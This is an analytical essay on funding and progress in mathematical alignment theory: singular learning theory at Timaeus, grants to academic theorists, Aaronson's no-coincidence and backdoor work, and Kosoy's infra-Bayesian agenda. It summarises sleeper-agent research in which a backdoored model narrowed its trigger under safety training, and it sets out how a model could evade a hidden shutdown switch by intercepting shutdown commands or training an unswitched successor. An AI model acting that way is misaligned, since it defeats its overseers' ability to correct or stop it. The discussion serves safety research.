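Developers train networks by gradient descent, which follows a single path downhill, while Watanabe's theorems concern a Bayesian learner, which assigns a probability to every setting of the weights. If gradient descent starts near the w² solution above, it will settle there and never reach the flatter one, whatever their free energies. On the old invoice records, a Bayesian learner would spread its probability along the whole line of good settings, but gradient descent stops at one point that depends on its starting weights. Furman and Lau's *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) acknowledges that singular models are best understood in the Bayesian case.

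The usual reply is that the coefficient describes the loss around the final weights, however training reached them. The ResNet results support this, since changes to gradient descent moved the coefficient in a consistent direction. This reply supports using the coefficient as a measurement, but to predict which solution training will reach, researchers would also have to show that gradient descent roughly follows the free-energy formula. So far they have examples of this in small networks but no general theorem.

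A further objection is that a preference for flat solutions doesn't explain why networks generalise well. The alignment researcher Joar Skalse raised this objection in *My criticism of singular learning theory* (2023), which Timaeus listed alongside its own work in its first progress report. In the invoice network, for example, all the pairs of weights on the line have the same coefficient, 1/2, so the theory gives no reason to favour the pair that passes the honest foreign supplier over the pair that flags it. Even when one solution is flatter than another, its flatness doesn't explain why it should be right about new cases.

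In the coefficient's defence, it depends on the data as well as the network, unlike a count of weights. *Patterning* (2026) makes the more modest claim that the coefficient determines which of several solutions with equal loss a Bayesian learner favours. That would be valuable if it carried over to real training, because alignment researchers often want to know which of two equally successful solutions a network has learned. The favoured solution may still not be the one people want. In early 2024 Timaeus made inductive biases and behaviour under distribution shift new research priorities, and said that the work on distribution shift would need substantial progress in the theory.

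### The link to alignment

Timaeus's 2024 proposal gives an example of how the theory might bear on safety. Evan Hubinger and colleagues had trained a language model to misbehave when it saw a particular trigger, then tried to remove the behaviour by finding inputs that set it off and training against them. The model instead learned to respond to a narrower trigger. Narrowing the trigger may have been a simpler change than deleting the behaviour, and training may tend to produce simpler changes. Researchers could use the free-energy formula to test this guess by estimating the coefficients of the two outcomes and seeing which is lower.

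The proposal included four such projects. One would study these preferences for simple changes, and another would detect hidden triggers. A third would examine the way long prompts full of bad examples can break a model's safety training. The last would test models by examining their internal structure instead of their answers.

| Project | Outcome by August 2026, according to Timaeus |
|---|---|
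| Preference for simple changes | A position paper, and continuing work on biases in reward models |
| Detecting hidden triggers | Timaeus built no detector, but other researchers succeeded with a closely related method |
| Long prompts full of bad examples | Not done, though Timaeus studied related questions |
| Test based on internal structure | Unpublished, with some ideas reused in a paper on compressing models |

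Timaeus asked for $670,000 and received $80,680, about 12%, so the list isn't a fair test of what the full project would have achieved. But lack of money is only part of the explanation, since other funders soon gave Timaeus more than $670,000, and Timaeus says its priorities also changed. The success with hidden triggers, though someone else's work, is the best sign that this line of research can lead to practical tools.

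Adam Gleave, who runs the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, supported the application but said he hadn't evaluated the research in depth and couldn't judge whether the approach was tractable. He was wary because other elegant theories of neural networks had explained little about real ones. His case for the grant was mostly about the team, which is a common basis for funding theory that the funder can't assess. He expected Timaeus to recognise a dead end if it reached one and turn to something else. Gleave also disclosed that he advised Timaeus informally and that Hoogland worked from FAR.AI's offices.

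The research could also make AI more dangerous, because a theory of how networks generalise would help anyone who trains them. The first proposal included money for a confidential assessment of whether the work might speed up AI development. Timaeus thought the risk was low for the first year but was less sure about the longer term.

### Who paid, and on what evidence

Timaeus's first money came in August 2023 from four regrantors at Manifund, a charitable funding platform. According to Manifund (2026), Hubinger, Ryan Kidd, Rachel Weinberg and Marcus Abramovitch gave a total of $143,000. The money was for six months of work to find out whether developmental interpretability was viable. The team had preliminary results on the toy model and a theory backed by decades of mathematics, and it had recently held a conference that drew about 40 people in person and 140 online. The team had no other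 funding, according to Manifund's page for the proposal. By the launch in October, Hubinger was also one of Timaeus's two listed advisers.

| Award | Sum | Main evidence by then |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023, Manifund regrantors | $143,000 | The theory and preliminary work on the toy model |
| Late 2023, Survival and Flourishing Fund | $455,000 | A sampling method for the coefficient, and transitions in the toy model |
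| 2024, Survival and Flourishing Fund | $343,000 | Accurate estimates in linear networks with up to 100 million weights, and stages in transformers with up to 3 million |
| 2024, Manifund donors | $80,680 | Much the same |
| January 2025, Open Philanthropy | $1,557,000 | Also the specialised attention heads and the trade-off between methods in regression transformers |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's figures are again for recommended grants. The Long-Term Future Fund and another small funder, AISTOF, also contributed before mid-2024. Timaeus said then that it had raised $800,000 since its launch.

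Open Philanthropy gave Timaeus two grants for operating expenses. Good Ventures' *Timaeus* (2025) explains in one sentence that Timaeus wanted to understand how training data and network design determine generalisation, and that this "could lead to valuable applications in AI alignment". Together, the grants exceeded everything Manifund's donors and the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given Timaeus by then.

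The funder therefore had more evidence than the regrantors, but little of it bore directly on safety. The sampling method worked where mathematicians already knew the answer. Timaeus had found stages in real transformers, but the models had at most 3 million weights, and the findings came from Timaeus and its collaborators. Around the time of the grants, Timaeus claimed to have reached billions of weights. Nobody had used the theory to find or fix a safety problem. Ji and colleagues' mixed results came more than a year later, so the funder couldn't have taken them into account.

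Jake Mendel, who had joined Open Philanthropy two months earlier, knew the subject unusually well and had co-authored Chen's 2023 paper on the toy model. Good Ventures' entry doesn't name the investigator, and the investigation may have begun before Mendel arrived. If he was involved, the funder had a rare chance to judge the mathematics on its merits, but his past work with Murfet's group would have given him a reason to like it.

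The grants fit the "real-world validity" condition that Open Philanthropy published a month later. Timaeus was a much easier case than MIRI by that standard. Researchers can at least try to measure the central quantity of singular learning theory in a trained network, and a group with no stake in the theory could later run experiments that counted partly against it.

The total that Timaeus received from the funder is less certain. In a post about the rewards of early donations, Manifund wrote that Timaeus got "two larger grants of $2m and $1.5m" from Coefficient Giving in 2025. The $1.5 million is probably the sum of the two January grants, rounded down. The $2 million could be a mistake, or it could be a separate grant from later in the year, which would bring the total to about $3.5 million. The confirmed figure is the $1,557,000 that both Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy list for Timaeus,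 though a later grant would have had its own entry.

Other funders continued to support Timaeus. The UK government's AI Security Institute funded some of the later research, including the paper on compressing models. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended up to $276,000 in 2025 and up to $829,000 in 2026. The 2026 figure includes $144,000 from Dustin Moskovitz, one of Coefficient Giving's main donors. In June 2026 Timaeus announced that it was merging into Resolution, the organisation to which Coefficient Giving gave $160 million.

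## Grants to academic theorists and mathematicians

Besides organizations dedicated to alignment, such as ARC and Timaeus, Open Philanthropy also funded university researchers, many of whom had made their names in other subjects. It usually published only a sentence or two about each of these grants, so their purpose is often unclear. The following grants funded theory or work close to it.

| Recipient | Sum | Term | Stated purpose |
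|---|---|---|---|
| Jared Kaplan and Brice Ménard, Johns Hopkins | $55,000 | Not stated | Principles behind neural network training and performance |
| Chris Maddison, Toronto | $520,000 | Four years | Understanding, predicting and controlling machine learning systems |
| Two of Elad Hazan's students, Princeton | $500,000 | Four years | Courses, teaching and research, to explore a move from optimisation to alignment |
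| Tom Goldstein, Maryland | $350,000 | Three years | How neural networks generalise |
| Scott Aaronson, Texas | $1,650,000 | Three years | AI safety and computational complexity |
| Three engineers, Southern California | $400,000 | Not stated | Mathematical guardrails against misaligned behaviour |

These grants total about $3.5 million, nearly half of it for Aaronson. The source for the last grant is USC Viterbi's *USC Engineers Offer Solutions to Stop Unsafe AI Behaviors* (2026). The list excludes theorists funded through the 2021 call and PhD fellows, one of whom, according to Open Philanthropy, studied how the randomness in training affects which solution a network reaches. Open Philanthropy gave another $153,820 to Clark Barrett and his student Scott Viteri at Stanford for "research on AI alignment", without specifying what kind.

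### Aaronson's group in Texas

Aaronson is a theoretical computer scientist who spent most of his career studying what quantum computers can and can't do. He moved into alignment in 2022 with a two-year leave at OpenAI. The grant dates from May 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *The University of Texas at Austin*, and pays for research on AI safety and computational complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory different problems require. Aaronson said in *Theoretical Computer Science for AI Alignment … and More* that he would use it to build a group of students and postdocs. He also wanted the group to be a "consulting shop" where alignment researchers could bring their mathematical problems.

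Aaronson said in *Theory and AI Alignment*, a talk he gave to a workshop of the UK's AI Security Institute, that after a few years he still had no systematic answer to what theorists can do for alignment, only a collection of separate problems. The one his group has published on came from ARC, which his former student Paul Christiano founded.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

The mathematician Timothy Gowers has suggested that when an outrageous coincidence turns up in mathematics, there is a reason for it. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns a restricted version of this idea into a precise conjecture about random circuits.

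Suppose a circuit built from simple, randomly chosen reversible gates takes 30 bits as input and returns 30 bits. About a million of its possible inputs end in ten zeros. If the outputs behaved like coin flips, about one in a thousand of those inputs, or roughly 1,000, would give an output that also ends in ten zeros. The chance that none would is about one in 10⁴⁴⁵. Anyone who found a circuit with no such input would assume that something in its wiring was responsible.

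ARC conjectures that a fast checking program could confirm this. The program receives a circuit and a proposed explanation, and accepts or rejects the explanation. It must accept at least one explanation for every circuit with the strange property, and reject every explanation for at least 99% of random circuits. An explanation therefore only has to point to some structure that at most 1% of random circuits share, and doesn't have to prove that the circuit has the property.

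For a neural network, the property might be that no input makes all the outputs negative, where "all negative" stands for a catastrophe. One bad input shows that a network is unsafe, but showing that there isn't one is much harder. The conjecture concerns whether a short explanation can at least give strong evidence that there isn't. If the conjecture is false, a network could behave in an extraordinarily unlikely way for no reason that anyone could efficiently check, which would limit what people can learn from its weights.

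Aaronson suspects the conjecture is false. In a comment under *A computational no-coincidence principle*, Eric Neyman of ARC wrote that many theoretical computer scientists think so too. A proof either way would be informative, which makes this a better question than many in alignment theory, but nobody has found one.

### Asking the question about networks

Random circuits may be very different from neural networks. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, tried to move the question to networks with random weights, and credited the grant in a footnote. (John Dunbar was an undergraduate at the time.)

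The strange property has to be astronomically unlikely, which requires a random network's outputs on different inputs to be nearly independent. For many networks they aren't. Suppose a network's neurons replace negative values with zero, a rule called ReLU. If two inputs produce values with correlation k at one layer, the correlation at the next layer is

C(k) = E[σ(z₁)σ(z₂)] / E[σ(z)²]

where σ is the neuron's rule, z follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and z₁ and z₂ are two such values with correlation k. The formula is exact only for infinitely wide networks. Starting from a correlation of 0.5, it gives these values:

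| Layers later | ReLU | ReLU shifted down by 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Limit | 1 | 0 |

In the middle column, the network gradually stops distinguishing between the two inputs. A ReLU neuron never gives a negative value, and its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. Every input shares that average, so even two uncorrelated inputs would have a correlation of 0.32 one layer later. Subtracting 0.40 from each neuron's output removes the shared part, and the correlation falls toward zero.

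Dunbar and Aaronson proved that this happens for every non-linear rule whose average, E[σ(z)], is zero, and for no others. The conjecture makes sense for random networks that use such rules. In ordinary ReLU networks, nearly all inputs end up with the same output, so the property isn't rare enough for the question to be interesting.

The theorem requires the network's width to grow exponentially with its depth, and the derivation drops correction terms on the assumption that they stay small. The theorem also doesn't cover trained networks. Aaronson said it lets people ask Christiano's question properly but doesn't answer it. That is reasonable progress for the first few months of a three-year grant, but it is far from meeting the funder's condition that theory should hold for real networks.

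### A hidden off switch

Another of Aaronson's problems concerns backdoors, secret inputs that make a model behave in a special way. Attackers usually use them, but Aaronson suggests that developers could use one as a safety measure. They would train a model to shut down when it receives a secret phrase, and hide the phrase so well that the model couldn't find it by studying its own weights.

Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues argued in 2022 that this kind of hiding is possible for certain kinds of model, if some standard assumptions in cryptography hold. Other researchers have since found technical problems with the paper, and Aaronson thinks the matter needs more work. If the method is sound, it could also hide a hostile backdoor from people inspecting a model.

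Even a perfectly hidden switch might not be much use, because a model could get around it without finding the phrase. It could wrap itself in a simple program that intercepts anything resembling a shutdown and replaces it with some other action, or train a second model with the same goals and no switch. Aaronson would therefore like a definition of a backdoor that a model can remove only by giving up abilities that serve its goals, but nobody has one yet.

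Neyman more recently asked whether a short digest would always serve as well as the full record of a network's training, which is enormous. The question bears on ARC's plan to watch networks as they train. Aaronson's possible counterexample comes from cryptography. Suppose the training record is a huge number x, and every question has the form "what is the remainder when cˣ is divided by N?" If N is 15 and x is 1,003, the digest can be just 3, the remainder when x is divided by 8, because c¹⁰⁰³ and c³ leave the same remainder when divided by 15 for any c that shares no factor with 15. But finding the 8 requires the factors of N, and nobody knows how to factor a product of two very large primes quickly, so a short digest would exist but whoever held the record would have no known way to compute it quickly.

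### New questions or new labels

A sceptic could say that such grants pay academics to continue their existing research under a more fashionable name. Goldstein's grant is a good test of this, because its stated subject, how neural networks generalise, is a standard topic in machine learning. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025), for instance, concerns how well models learn new tasks from examples in a prompt when those tasks differ from the ones in training. The "alignment" in its title is the match between the two sets of tasks. Its funders include the US National Science Foundation, the defence research agency DARPA and the Simons Collaboration on the Physics of Learning and Neural Computation. Nobody presents the paper as safety research, yet it would fit the description of Goldstein's grant.

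The history of that grant doesn't help to separate them. Open Philanthropy made it under a scheme for people who had lost money promised by FTX's Future Fund. Longterm Wiki's *Grant* dates the grant to August 2023. Goldstein may have had a particular safety question in mind, but the public description doesn't contain one.

Aaronson's work on the no-coincidence conjecture uses ordinary tools from the theory of wide networks, but the question came from people worried about what might be hidden in a network, and complexity theorists had no other reason to ask it. Standard theories of generalisation mostly describe average error on new inputs drawn from the same source as the training data. A scheming model could score very well on that measure. Aaronson calls alignment itself a problem of generalisation to unfamiliar inputs.

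So a useful test is whether concern about alignment changed the research question. Outsiders can't easily judge this, though, and many people work in both learning theory and AI safety. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) thanks both learning theorists and AI safety researchers, including Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus, and says the two groups overlap.

A reader of Aaronson's announcement worried that theoretical computer science was being shaped to look important, and asked why proofs would help more than engineering. Aaronson replied that his field had created the foundations of modern cryptography, so it was at least worth finding out whether it could do something similar for AI safety. He also repeated an argument he had heard from Ilya Sutskever and others at OpenAI that "we tried it and it worked" isn't good enough when the concern is safety. The cryptography example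 is encouraging, but cryptographers can say exactly what counts as breaking a code, whereas Aaronson admits that nobody knows how to state "this AI will be nice" mathematically. He suggests that this might be 90% of the problem.

The other defence of these grants is that they bring in new people. Open Philanthropy gave this reason for the Princeton grant, which it filed under growing the community rather than under AI risk, and it meant Maddison's grant to pay for three students and a postdoc. If the researchers would have done the same work with public money, the funder has bought very little. That assumption was less safe by 2025. In the post announcing his grant, Aaronson noted a report that the National Science Foundation had just halved its new graduate fellowships. Such a shortage makes private money more valuable, but it also gives academics a stronger reason to relabel their work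 as alignment research.

### Ten million dollars in 12 days

Coefficient Giving's largest known grant for new people in mathematics is an initial $10 million for an institute set up by Jacob Tsimerman. He won the Fields Medal in July 2026 for his part in proving the André–Oort conjecture, a problem far from machine learning. He soon went to OpenAI to work on AI safety, which he called the most important issue of our time, according to BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize*.

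Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* cites the grant as an example of faster grantmaking. Coefficient Giving approved it 12 days after the first conversation, whereas an investigation alone used to take months. A typical grant now needs active agreement from only one person besides the main investigator.

*Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that the Mathematical AI Safety Institute will bring up to 30 mathematics professors to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester to learn from and work with the people building the most advanced models. The institute aims to develop reusable methods for quantifying the risks of AI. Tsimerman will be scientific director while on leave from the University of Toronto.

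The institute seems to meet a need. The page for Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's six-week programme in late 2025, *Focus Period, ‘Mathematical Science of AI Safety’*, says that many mathematicians want to contribute but don't have a clear way in. A Fields medallist is also well placed to persuade professors who would ignore a stranger's invitation.

A semester may not be long enough. Aaronson had spent years around alignment researchers and was still asking them for problems, so 30 newcomers could spend much of their stay looking for something to prove. The institute's scientific director also works for one of the companies whose risks the institute hopes to measure. That should help with access to models and engineers, but it could make the institute's findings less convincing to outsiders. The funder can't have learned much about either problem in 12 days. It was mostly betting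 on Tsimerman, with a sum nearly three times the total of the university grants in the table.

### The UK's Alignment Project

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has funded research through a slower, more conventional process. It launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million, and total funding has since reached £27 million. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans, including their explanations of how the research would lead to safer AI. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals, and 60 won grants. Panels like this are one way to address the shortage of expertise that Coefficient Giving's staff complain about.

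Several of the winners work on problems that appear elsewhere in alignment theory:

- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose behaviour should follow a known probability distribution. This should make it easier to predict which solution training will reach, and they hope to steer it towards complex solutions that are aligned and away from simpler ones that aren't.
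- Bei Jiang at the University of Alberta will estimate the rate of very rare failures in language models, as ARC does, but with standard statistical tools that she thinks researchers have neglected.
- The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris will study, among other things, how to control an AI system by deciding what it remembers and forgets.

The sceptic's complaint also applies to the physicist Yonatan Kahn's project. Kahn will use simulated particle-physics data, for which researchers know the true underlying quantities, to test theories of how AI learns, generalises and scales. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes the project as a study of fundamental questions in AI theory, and an ordinary science funder could have funded it unchanged.

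The largest contribution AISI has itemised is £5.6 million from OpenAI, about a fifth of the total. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues that independent theoretical research matters most if today's dominant methods do not scale as expected. OpenAI says it has no influence over which projects win funding. AISI's other partners include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences, Canadian and Australian public bodies, and the British research agency ARIA, which also runs the Safeguarded AI programme.

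Coefficient Giving isn't on AISI's list. Some of its money could have reached the project through another partner, such as the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, but there is no public sign of that. Ganguli, at least, has received money from both the project and Open Philanthropy, which chose him as one of the winners of its 2021 call.

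## The learning-theoretic agenda

Vanessa Kosoy, of the mathematics faculty at the Technion in Israel, has been working since at least 2018 on something close to Aaronson's problem of defining a "nice" AI mathematically. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), she says her programme aims for a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents. She hopes it will let researchers prove, under stated assumptions, that an AI acts for its user.

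Kosoy compares such proofs to those in cryptography, where a provably secure protocol doesn't protect someone whose password is easy to guess. A proof wouldn't make anyone certain that a system is safe, but it would leave only its assumptions to check. She thinks experiments aren't enough, because without a theory it is very hard to tell whether their results will carry over to larger systems or new designs.

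Kosoy starts from AIXI, an idealised agent devised by Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every world that a computer program could describe, gives simpler ones more probability, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it. Kosoy's agenda is close to agent foundations, but it puts much more weight on learning, especially on how much data and computing power an agent needs.

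### Regret

Suppose an agent chooses 1,000 times between two slot machines. One pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agent doesn't know which is which. Always playing the better machine would earn 700 on average, and the agent's regret is how much less than that it earns. If it tries each machine 50 times and then stays with the one that paid more, its regret is about 20, because it played the worse machine 50 times and earned 0.4 less on average each time.

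A regret bound is a theorem that the regret stays below some limit in every world of a given class. The limit depends on the number of plays, T. A limit of 10√T allows an average regret of 0.1 per play over 10,000 plays, but only 0.01 over a million, so the agent must be learning. If the limit grows in proportion to T, the agent may go on losing the same amount per play forever.

For an AI meant to learn what people want, such a theorem would show how long the learning takes. MIRI's logical induction has only an asymptotic guarantee, which holds once enough time has passed, and Kosoy criticises it for lacking useful convergence rates.

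Some worlds are simple to describe but take very long to learn. If the reward depends on typing a random password of 20 binary digits, a few lines describe the world completely, but the agent has about a million passwords to try.

Irreversible mistakes, which Kosoy calls traps, are a more serious difficulty. Suppose that in one world the left button leads to permanent reward and the right one to permanent ruin, and in another world the buttons are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in has to guess, and it can't recover from a wrong guess. A regret bound therefore can't cover both worlds, so theorists usually assume that traps don't exist. That is a big assumption for a safety programme, since the disasters alignment researchers worry about most are permanent. Kosoy suggests, among other things, that an agent could start with actions known to be safe and use them to discover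 others, but this is still a research direction.

### When the true world isn't on the list

Most regret bounds also assume realizability, meaning that the true world is among the agent's hypotheses. A Bayesian agent, which assigns a probability to each hypothesis, does well if one of the hypotheses is right.

Suppose instead that a coin has a 60% chance of heads, but an agent considers only two possibilities, 90% and 30%. After 100 tosses with 60 heads, the odds favour the 30% hypothesis by about 150,000 to 1. The agent is now almost certain of something false, and it will refuse to pay 0.5 for a bet on heads that is worth 0.6. More tosses will usually make it more confident.

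An agent smaller than its world can't achieve realizability, which requires one of its hypotheses to describe the world exactly, by adding more hypotheses. Appel and Kosoy (2025) point out in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that the physical world is far more complex than any agent inside it, so a list that included an exact description would be impossibly long. The world also contains the agent and others like it. If Alice predicts Bob by simulating him while Bob simulates Alice, the simulation never ends. Even AIXI, which has unlimited computing power, has no hypotheses for worlds that contain another AIXI. Gelb's *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025) calls the case without realizability the most realistic one for this reason.

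### Infra-Bayesianism

Kosoy's answer is infra-Bayesianism, which she developed with Alex Appel, according to the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021). In a later episode, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), she says it borrows from the theory of imprecise probability, which had been used mostly by decision theorists and economists.

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be a whole set of probability distributions. The agent values each action by its expected payoff under the worst distribution in the set, and picks the action for which this value is highest. If Ψ is the set and f the payoff, the value is

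E_Ψ[f] = min over μ in Ψ of E_μ[f]

Suppose an agent knows only that a coin's chance of heads lies between 0.3 and 0.7. It can choose between a bet that pays 1 on heads and a sure 0.4. The bet is worth 0.3 in the worst case, so an agent that plans for the worst case takes the sure 0.4. A Bayesian who assigns heads a probability of 0.5 values the bet at 0.5 and takes it.

The infra-Bayesian also prefers the sure 0.4 to a bet on tails. Even a pessimistic Bayesian would accept at least one of the two bets, because it has to consider at least one side 50% likely or more.

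The coin's chance of heads may also change from toss to toss, or an opponent who has studied the agent may choose it, as long as it stays within the range. The agent therefore no longer needs a complete description of the world, only a hypothesis that correctly describes part of it. Appel and Kosoy give the example of a household robot, which can describe its own movements fairly well with fixed probabilities but can describe the people around it only with a range of possible behaviour. That behaviour may depend on how the robot has treated them.

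The drawback is a lower standard of success. Appel and Kosoy measure regret against the best payoff that a true hypothesis guarantees. In the coin example this is 0.4, so an agent that always takes the sure payment has no regret, even if the coin lands heads 70% of the time. If the agent also considers the more precise hypothesis that the chance of heads is always at least 0.6, and this is true, it must learn to earn about 0.6 per toss to have low regret.

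Updating on evidence is trickier for an agent that judges bets by their worst case over a set of distributions than for a Bayesian. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. A bet on "black or yellow" wins with probability 2/3, while a bet on "red or yellow" wins with probability only 1/3 in the worst case, when there are no yellow balls. The agent chooses "black or yellow". It then learns that the ball drawn isn't yellow and is allowed to change its bet. If it simply updates every distribution in its set, red has a probability of at least 1/3 and black may have a probability of 0, so the agent switches to red, though it had planned to stay with black.

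The infra-Bayesian rule avoids this by keeping track of what each bet would have paid if the ball had been yellow. The fewer black balls there are, the more yellow ones there must be, so the two cancel out. The agent still values "black or yellow" at 2/3 and sticks to its plan. Kosoy notes that the rule is equivalent to an earlier one that Gilboa and Schmeidler stated in different mathematical language.

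Whether an agent should plan for the worst case at all is unsettled. Kosoy has conjectured that worst-case planning is the only way of choosing that satisfies a few axioms, and thinks a proof would resolve much of the doubt.

### Theorems and a first experiment

The strongest theorems to date are Appel and Kosoy's. Their algorithm forecasts the results of each action with an imaginary prediction market, an idea that comes partly from logical induction. Each hypothesis has a bettor, and the algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. If the odds kept contradicting a true hypothesis, its bettor would keep winning and eventually own more than that fixed total, so the contradiction can't continue. Another bettor profits whenever the market's forecast of reward is too high, which keeps the algorithm from overestimating reward.

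If there are a million hypotheses and each round can add at most 1 to the forecasting error, the total error stays below about 19 with 99% probability, no matter how many rounds there are. The algorithm uses the forecasts to choose actions that either earn high reward or help tell the hypotheses apart.

Appel and Kosoy apply this to an agent that plays T episodes of H steps each, in a world with S states and A actions. Apart from a constant and some logarithms, its regret is at most

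H√(S³AT)

For long runs this improves on the best earlier bound, which grew like T^⅔. If one ignores the constant and the logarithms, then in a tiny world with ten states, five actions and 20 steps per episode, the bound is useless for about the first 2 million episodes because it exceeds the most the agent could lose. After 200 million episodes it limits the average loss to about 0.1 per episode, where the best guaranteed payoff is at most 1.

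The theorem avoids traps because every episode starts afresh. It requires one of the agent's hypotheses to be true, though it need not be complete. Appel and Kosoy don't claim that the algorithm is fast enough to run, and they leave open whether a fast one could achieve a similar bound. More generally, they identify a quantity that, for a given set of hypotheses, largely determines whether any agent can learn at a reasonable rate.

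Kosoy has also applied the idea to prediction without actions, under the name "ambiguous online learning". The learner may give several answers at once and can get credit if one of them is right.

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues present what they call the first working infra-Bayesian learner. In one test, agents chose between two slot machines. The probability of a reward was between 0.3 and 0.7 on the first machine and between 0.4 and 0.8 on the second, and both probabilities could change at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always played the second machine, which guaranteed it an average reward of at least 0.4. The Bayesian agents did worse in their worst case, but only because each started out certain of one extreme combination of probabilities. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge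 that a Bayesian agent that spread its belief evenly over the ranges would also have played the second machine.

Another test is more relevant to safety. One machine gave a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%, but in "risky" worlds the first machine also had a small chance of a loss of 1,000. The Bayesian agents started with a fixed probability that the world was risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent assigned no such probability and planned for the worse case.

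| True share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did as well in risky worlds as a Bayesian with the right beliefs, and far better than one with badly wrong beliefs. In mostly safe worlds its median regret was about 100 times as high, equivalent to choosing the worse machine 99 times. The agent was cautious only because Aryal and colleagues had included the risky world among its hypotheses, so it too would have been unprepared for a danger that nobody had thought of.

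They also tested a game against a predictor that reads the agent's policy. One box always holds 1, and a second holds 10 if the predictor expects the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The agent correctly took only the second box whenever the predictor was more than 55% accurate. AI systems may face similar situations when people or other AIs predict their behavior. But in this test the agent already knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. Aryal and colleagues add that their regret bounds still grow in proportion to time and that their agent handles only very small problems.

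### A protocol for acting on the user's values

None of these theorems mentions a user. Kosoy's proposal for connecting the theory to alignment is Physicalist Superimitation, in which an AI works out what its user is trying to achieve and pursues it more effectively than the user could. In its simplest version, the AI goes through its hypotheses about the universe and does the following for each:

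1. It finds all the agents in that universe.
2. It picks out the user, and discards the hypothesis if it finds no user or several.
3. It infers the user's utility function, a score for how much the user values each outcome.

It then chooses the policy with the highest expected score across all the remaining hypotheses.

Inferring goals is hard because any behaviour fits the theory that the agent wanted to behave exactly as it did. Kosoy would rule out that theory by penalising complicated explanations. Suppose a clerk has correctly checked 10,000 invoices. "She wants to catch fraud" is a short explanation that accounts for nearly all her decisions, while "she wants to make exactly these 10,000 decisions" is as long as the record of them. The same measure would help the AI decide which things in the universe count as agents.

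Kosoy imagines starting the AI in a room with one person. The AI watches the person through a camera, and the person sees everything it outputs. The AI could identify this person as its user because no other agent would have such a close two-way connection with it at the start. It would infer goals only from the user's past, so it would gain nothing by changing the user later.

The protocol depends on several assumptions that nobody has established, including that a person resembles an agent with a utility function closely enough for the inference to work. Kosoy replies to doubters that asking whether an AI is good for us already presupposes that we have fairly definite values. That is a fair point, but it doesn't show that a computer could recover those values from behaviour.

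The AI must also end up with beliefs its user would accept. An AI with great influence might conclude that someone is probably simulating it, and then do things its user would find catastrophic. Kosoy therefore wants the AI to describe the universe in terms of the computations the universe runs rather than the AI's own observations. She conjectures that two agents that do this will come to similar conclusions if they start with similar beliefs and share most of their evidence. Even if she is right, this would apply to the AI and its user only if the human user also counts as such an agent, which Kosoy considers unclear.

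In its 2023 form, this framework also couldn't represent wanting a computation not to run, such as a simulation of someone suffering. Kosoy called this by far the biggest issue with the framework and later sketched a solution.

Kosoy called the protocol informal and fairly speculative. She planned to finish most of the general theory first, then prove the protocol safe in an unrealistic model and gradually make the model more realistic. She expects the theory to help analyse other alignment methods too, so the case for it doesn't depend on this protocol.

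### Does it apply to neural networks?

The learners in these theorems aren't neural networks, and nobody has a practical version of the algorithm behind the best of them. Kosoy replies that researchers need to know what they want to guarantee before they can look for a practical algorithm for it. In some small worlds, practical algorithms already come close to an ideal Bayesian agent without doing its impossible calculations. She thinks the eventual system might be only loosely based on the formal model, with the theory showing that the differences don't matter.

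The order makes sense, but the last step is the hard one. Developers who trained a large network and called it an approximation of an infra-Bayesian agent would still need to show that the approximation was good enough in the situations that matter. Soares's defence of MIRI's logical ideals left the same problem unsolved.

Kosoy's theory may have a more direct connection to deep learning. She thinks today's networks may already learn roughly as it says a practical agent should, by favouring simple hypotheses that are rich enough to describe the world but easy to compute with. If so, a theory of such preferences would be a theory of deep learning's inductive biases. In 2023 she gave deep learning theory low priority, partly because many academics already worked on it and a breakthrough might make AI more capable. *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, a later funding application,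 lists as a main focus how learners exploit a world built from reusable parts. She said this work might explain how deep learning generalises, or lead to a competitive alternative.

The agenda only partly meets Open Philanthropy's 2025 condition of "real-world validity". Kosoy is trying to remove realizability, which is the kind of unrealistic assumption the funder complained about. But the best theorem still assumes that every episode starts afresh, it doesn't account for computing time, and none of its claims could be checked in a trained network. The work would probably have fitted best in Open Philanthropy's area for conceptual research, where the funder set a high standard for funding.

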